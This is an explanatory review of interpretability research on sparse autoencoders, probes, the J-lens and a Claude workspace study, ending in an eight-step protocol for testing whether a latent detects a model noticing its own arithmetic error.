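Masking reduced absorption in the sparsest SAEs and slightly increased it in the other two. On Pythia-160M, it reduced absorption at every L0, but it lowered explained variance by 0.9 percentage points when L0 was 20. The published scores have no error bars, so the smaller differences may be noise.

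It isn't obvious why masking works on first letters. Replacing the word "short" also removes its initial S, so the word still never appears without the letter. Masking could also cause a problem for the search for self-monitoring, because a model that reads text with 30% of the words missing is probably more uncertain than usual. The SAE might learn latents for damaged text that look like latents for uncertainty, though nobody seems to have tested this.

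### Do SAEs beat simpler methods?

A researcher who knows when a model has made an error can train an ordinary probe to detect it. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether SAEs improve on such probes, using 113 classification datasets and mainly Gemma 2 9B. For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on validation data, first from five ordinary methods and then from those five plus probes trained on SAE latents.

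With plenty of balanced data, the SAE probes were selected on 14 datasets, but including them slightly lowered average performance on test data. They didn't help when examples were scarce or one class was rare. On eight datasets where the test examples differed from the training examples, for instance in language, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression. In Narayanaswamy and colleagues' tests, masked training narrowed this kind of gap but didn't close it.

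One of the probes, for detecting the phrase "living room", had eight latents, including one for materials used in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant latent improved the probe's performance on the altered test data. A probe for the model's errors could similarly depend on a latent for long sums and fail when the errors concerned dates.

This is a good reason to start with an ordinary probe when the researcher already has labelled examples. It is weaker evidence on whether SAEs can suggest a feature that nobody had thought to look for. Kantamneni and colleagues don't rule out that SAEs are useful for other tasks.

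The evidence on steering with SAEs has become more favourable. In 2025, SAEs did badly on AxBench, a benchmark in which a language model rates how fluent steered text is and how well it follows the instruction and includes the intended concept. *Steering LLMs?* used the same benchmark but chose and labelled latents by how well their activity matched the tags people had given to Stack Exchange posts. Some sets of these latents steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA, which trains a small addition to the model's weights. They still did worse than putting the concept in the prompt.

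Random latents with public labels did about as badly as in the original benchmark, so poor selection and labelling probably explain much of the earlier failure. The researchers also tuned the strength separately for each latent, unlike in the original benchmark. But a high score means a latent can put a topic such as baseball into a text. A latent that makes a model write about mistakes could score just as well without helping the model notice any.

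### Reading a latent's role from the weights

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) describe latents without using any text. They compare a latent's encoder direction with the vectors for input tokens to see which tokens would turn it on. They compare its decoder direction with the directions that raise the scores of output tokens to see which tokens it promotes.

They also calculate how the latent affects the next attention layer. Each attention head compares a query from the current token with keys from earlier tokens, and attends most to the tokens whose keys match. For latents i and j, the score is

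s = (qᵢ · kⱼ)/√d

where qᵢ and kⱼ are what the latents' decoder directions contribute to the query and the key, and d is the length of those vectors. A latent can therefore change what a token looks for, or how much attention it gets from later tokens, without promoting any particular word.

Ablation confirmed these predictions. In 88% to 100% of pairs, removing a latent that promoted a recognisable group of words changed the score of its top word more than removing a matched latent did. Removing latents identified from their weights as specialised for queries typically changed attention at least 43 times as much as removing matched latents did.

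This method could help distinguish latents that word an apology from latents that help detect errors. A latent that promotes "sorry" and "oops" may contribute only to the wording of a correction. One that makes later tokens attend to a wrong digit might help the model find its mistake, even if the words it promotes have nothing to do with errors. The method avoids being misled by top contexts, but its directions still come from an SAE, so splitting, absorption and the choice of training text still affect them. It also covers only direct effects on tokens and on the next attention layer.

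### What a discovery score leaves open

Most searches rank latents by how strongly their activity correlates with some behaviour. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that such observations generally can't determine what happens when a researcher changes the latent. For example, suppose two directions always vary together in ordinary text and the model's answer depends on only one. Both will correlate perfectly with the answer, but changing the other direction will have no effect. Observing more of the same text can't reveal which direction the answer depends on.

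Researchers can get the missing information from the gradient, ∇F, which measures how quickly an output F changes as the activation moves in each direction. Guo and colleagues estimate the effect of an edit Δ as

α = average of Δ · ∇F

If removing a latent moves the activation 3 units and the output falls by 0.1 per unit in that direction, the estimated effect is −0.3. The estimate is most accurate for small edits, because the gradient can change as the activation moves.

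In one example, Gemma 2 9B completed the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the latent that ranked first in a search barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the one that ranked 23rd raised it from 34.9% to 40.3% with an edit a quarter of the size. Across four combinations of model and SAE, the gradient correctly predicted whether ablating a latent would raise or lower the output in 91% to 97% of cases where ablation had any effect. A linear probe was right in only 17% to 35% of them. It did worse than guessing probably in part because it read only the last token, so it predicted no change for latents that fired elsewhere.

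A latent for the word "oops" will strongly affect the probability of "oops" even if it doesn't detect errors. A test for error detection therefore needs to measure an output that depends on finding the error, such as the probability of the right digit when the model revises its answer.

### Finding directions without an SAE

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), by Gurnee and colleagues, finds a dictionary in a different way. Global workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. Such information can be used in reasoning and speech, so the researchers looked for representations that a model is ready to put into words.

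Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, starts with a small change to the residual stream at one layer. It measures how this changes the final layer at the same token and at later ones. The researchers average the result over 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂h_final/∂h

The score for a word is then roughly u · Jh, where u is the direction that raises the word's score at the final layer. This gives every token in the model's vocabulary its own direction at every layer. The averaging favours directions that tend to make the model say a word in many contexts over those that do so in only one.

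This definition doesn't involve an SAE, so the directions don't depend on an SAE's seed, width or sparsity penalty, and they can't be dead or absorbed the way a latent can. Each direction also has a word attached from the start, so no labeller has to guess one from top contexts.

The J-lens has similar problems. "Dog", "DOG" and "chien" can each have a direction, which resembles splitting, while an idea that needs several tokens may have none. Less than 10% of the variance in a layer lies in the J-space, so most of the activation remains unexplained. Averaging across contexts can also hide effects. If an error signal promotes "sorry" in half of all contexts and suppresses it equally in the other half, its average effect on the word is zero.

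### What the workspace study found about monitoring

Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. While Claude wrote only the numbers, the J-lens picked up "thoughts", "AI", "claude" and "consciousness", along with "halfway" and "done". The first four words may just reflect the request to introspect. "Halfway" and "done" are more interesting because they describe Claude's progress and appear in neither the prompt nor the answer.

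The best evidence of monitoring comes from a case in which Claude failed to suppress a thought that the researchers had told it not to have, and "damn" appeared in the J-space. This failure occurred in the activations, so Claude couldn't have learned of it by reading its own text. But characters in stories often fail when told not to think of something, and Claude may have represented that familiar outcome instead of detecting its own failure. Comparing successful and failed attempts under the same instruction would help settle this.

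In one experiment, Anthropic researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while Claude read a Spanish passage. Claude then said the passage was in French but continued it in Spanish, so another representation of the language must have controlled its writing. A self-monitoring signal could likewise affect behaviour automatically without entering the J-space, so its absence there is weak evidence that the model lacks one. The researchers also report that when they prevented Claude from using the J-space, it still interacted normally but lost its more complex reasoning abilities.

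Anthropic published three outside responses as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, see preliminary signs of self-monitoring. They had suggested testing whether the J-space represents confidence, errors and the limits of the model's knowledge, and they consider the appearance of "damn" to be this kind of result.

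Another proposed test separates knowing something from controlling a response. Researchers gave Claude a passage that implied France without naming it, then asked it either to name the country or to name a different one. Removing the "France" direction in earlier layers hardly affected Claude's ability to name France, but when asked for a different country, Claude wrongly named France about five times as often. The same design could show whether a representation of an error helps the model correct it or only helps it talk about errors.

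Patrick Butlin and colleagues accept that some representations are available for both reasoning and report, but aren't convinced that these form a single workspace. Gurnee and colleagues selected the directions for their influence on future words, so it may be unsurprising that these directions influence many parts of the model. Butlin and colleagues still call the results the most significant evidence of consciousness in language models from this kind of research, but remain very uncertain whether the models have experiences. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model.

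### Testing "the model notices its own error"

Suppose a dictionary contains a latent labelled "the model notices its own error". The contexts that activate it most strongly show a chat model getting a sum wrong and then writing "Wait, that's wrong". The checks below combine these methods with the controls from earlier sections, and nobody seems to have run all of them on one latent. The easier checks come first, because an intervention is hard to interpret if the latent responds to the wrong thing.

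1. Collect right and wrong answers from the model and record its activations just after each answer, before any correction. Compare the latent with an ordinary probe and with a classifier that sees only the question. If the classifier does as well as the latent, the latent may track difficult sums, so this check guards against mistaking a topic for a state of the model. If only the probe does well, the model may represent its errors somewhere else.

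2. Insert "Wait, that's wrong" into recipes and weather reports. A latent that fires there probably responds to a stock phrase that was common in the SAE's training text. The latent should instead fire on errors before any such words appear, including some that the model never corrects.

3. Put the same wrong sum in the assistant's turn, the user's turn and a quotation from another chatbot. If the latent fires equally in all three, it detects wrong sums in general, and the words "its own" in the label are unjustified. It isn't enough to compare a sum that the model wrote with an identical one that a researcher typed into the assistant's turn. The model would process the same tokens in the same way, so its activations would be identical. A better comparison uses cases where a probe shows that the model had computed the right answer but happened to write a wrong one. A latent that fires more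 on these slips than on sums the model had miscalculated may be comparing the text with the model's own result.

4. Repeat the search with other seeds, widths and training texts, and with a partly random SAE. If the latent's direction can't be recovered from each properly trained dictionary, or if the partly random SAE has an equally good "error" latent, the original latent may be an accident of training or a chance match.

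5. Test errors in dates, spelling and computer code. Estimate an error direction from the sums and measure it wherever the latent is silent. If the direction is weak there, the label is too broad, and the latent may be a narrow fragment for arithmetic. If the direction is strong, absorption or a threshold may have silenced the latent, and a Matryoshka SAE might recover a more general one.

6. Use the weights to see which words the latent promotes and how it affects attention. Then use the gradient to estimate its effect on both "sorry" and the corrected digit. A latent that affects only "sorry" belongs to the wording of apologies. This guards against treating a high discovery score as evidence of a role in correction.

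7. When the model has made an error that it would normally correct, set the latent to a value it takes after right answers, leaving the reconstruction error unchanged. Corrections should become rarer than after equally large changes along random directions or along other latents active on the same text. If they don't, even when the researcher resets related latents too, the latent probably isn't needed for correction. In the other direction, giving the latent a typical error value after a right answer should make the model check its work. If the model just announces a mistake and changes the answer to a wrong one, the latent may be producing the language of correction. Keeping to normal values guards against effects that appear only under extreme steering.

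8. Swap reconstruction errors between matched cases that the model does and doesn't correct. If its corrections follow the swapped error and not the latent, most of the useful signal lies outside the dictionary. The J-lens offers another comparison. Words such as "wrong" may become active before the model writes them, and resetting the latent should weaken them if it supplies that signal. If corrections become rarer but these words don't change, the latent may still help the model correct itself, through a route that the J-lens doesn't detect.
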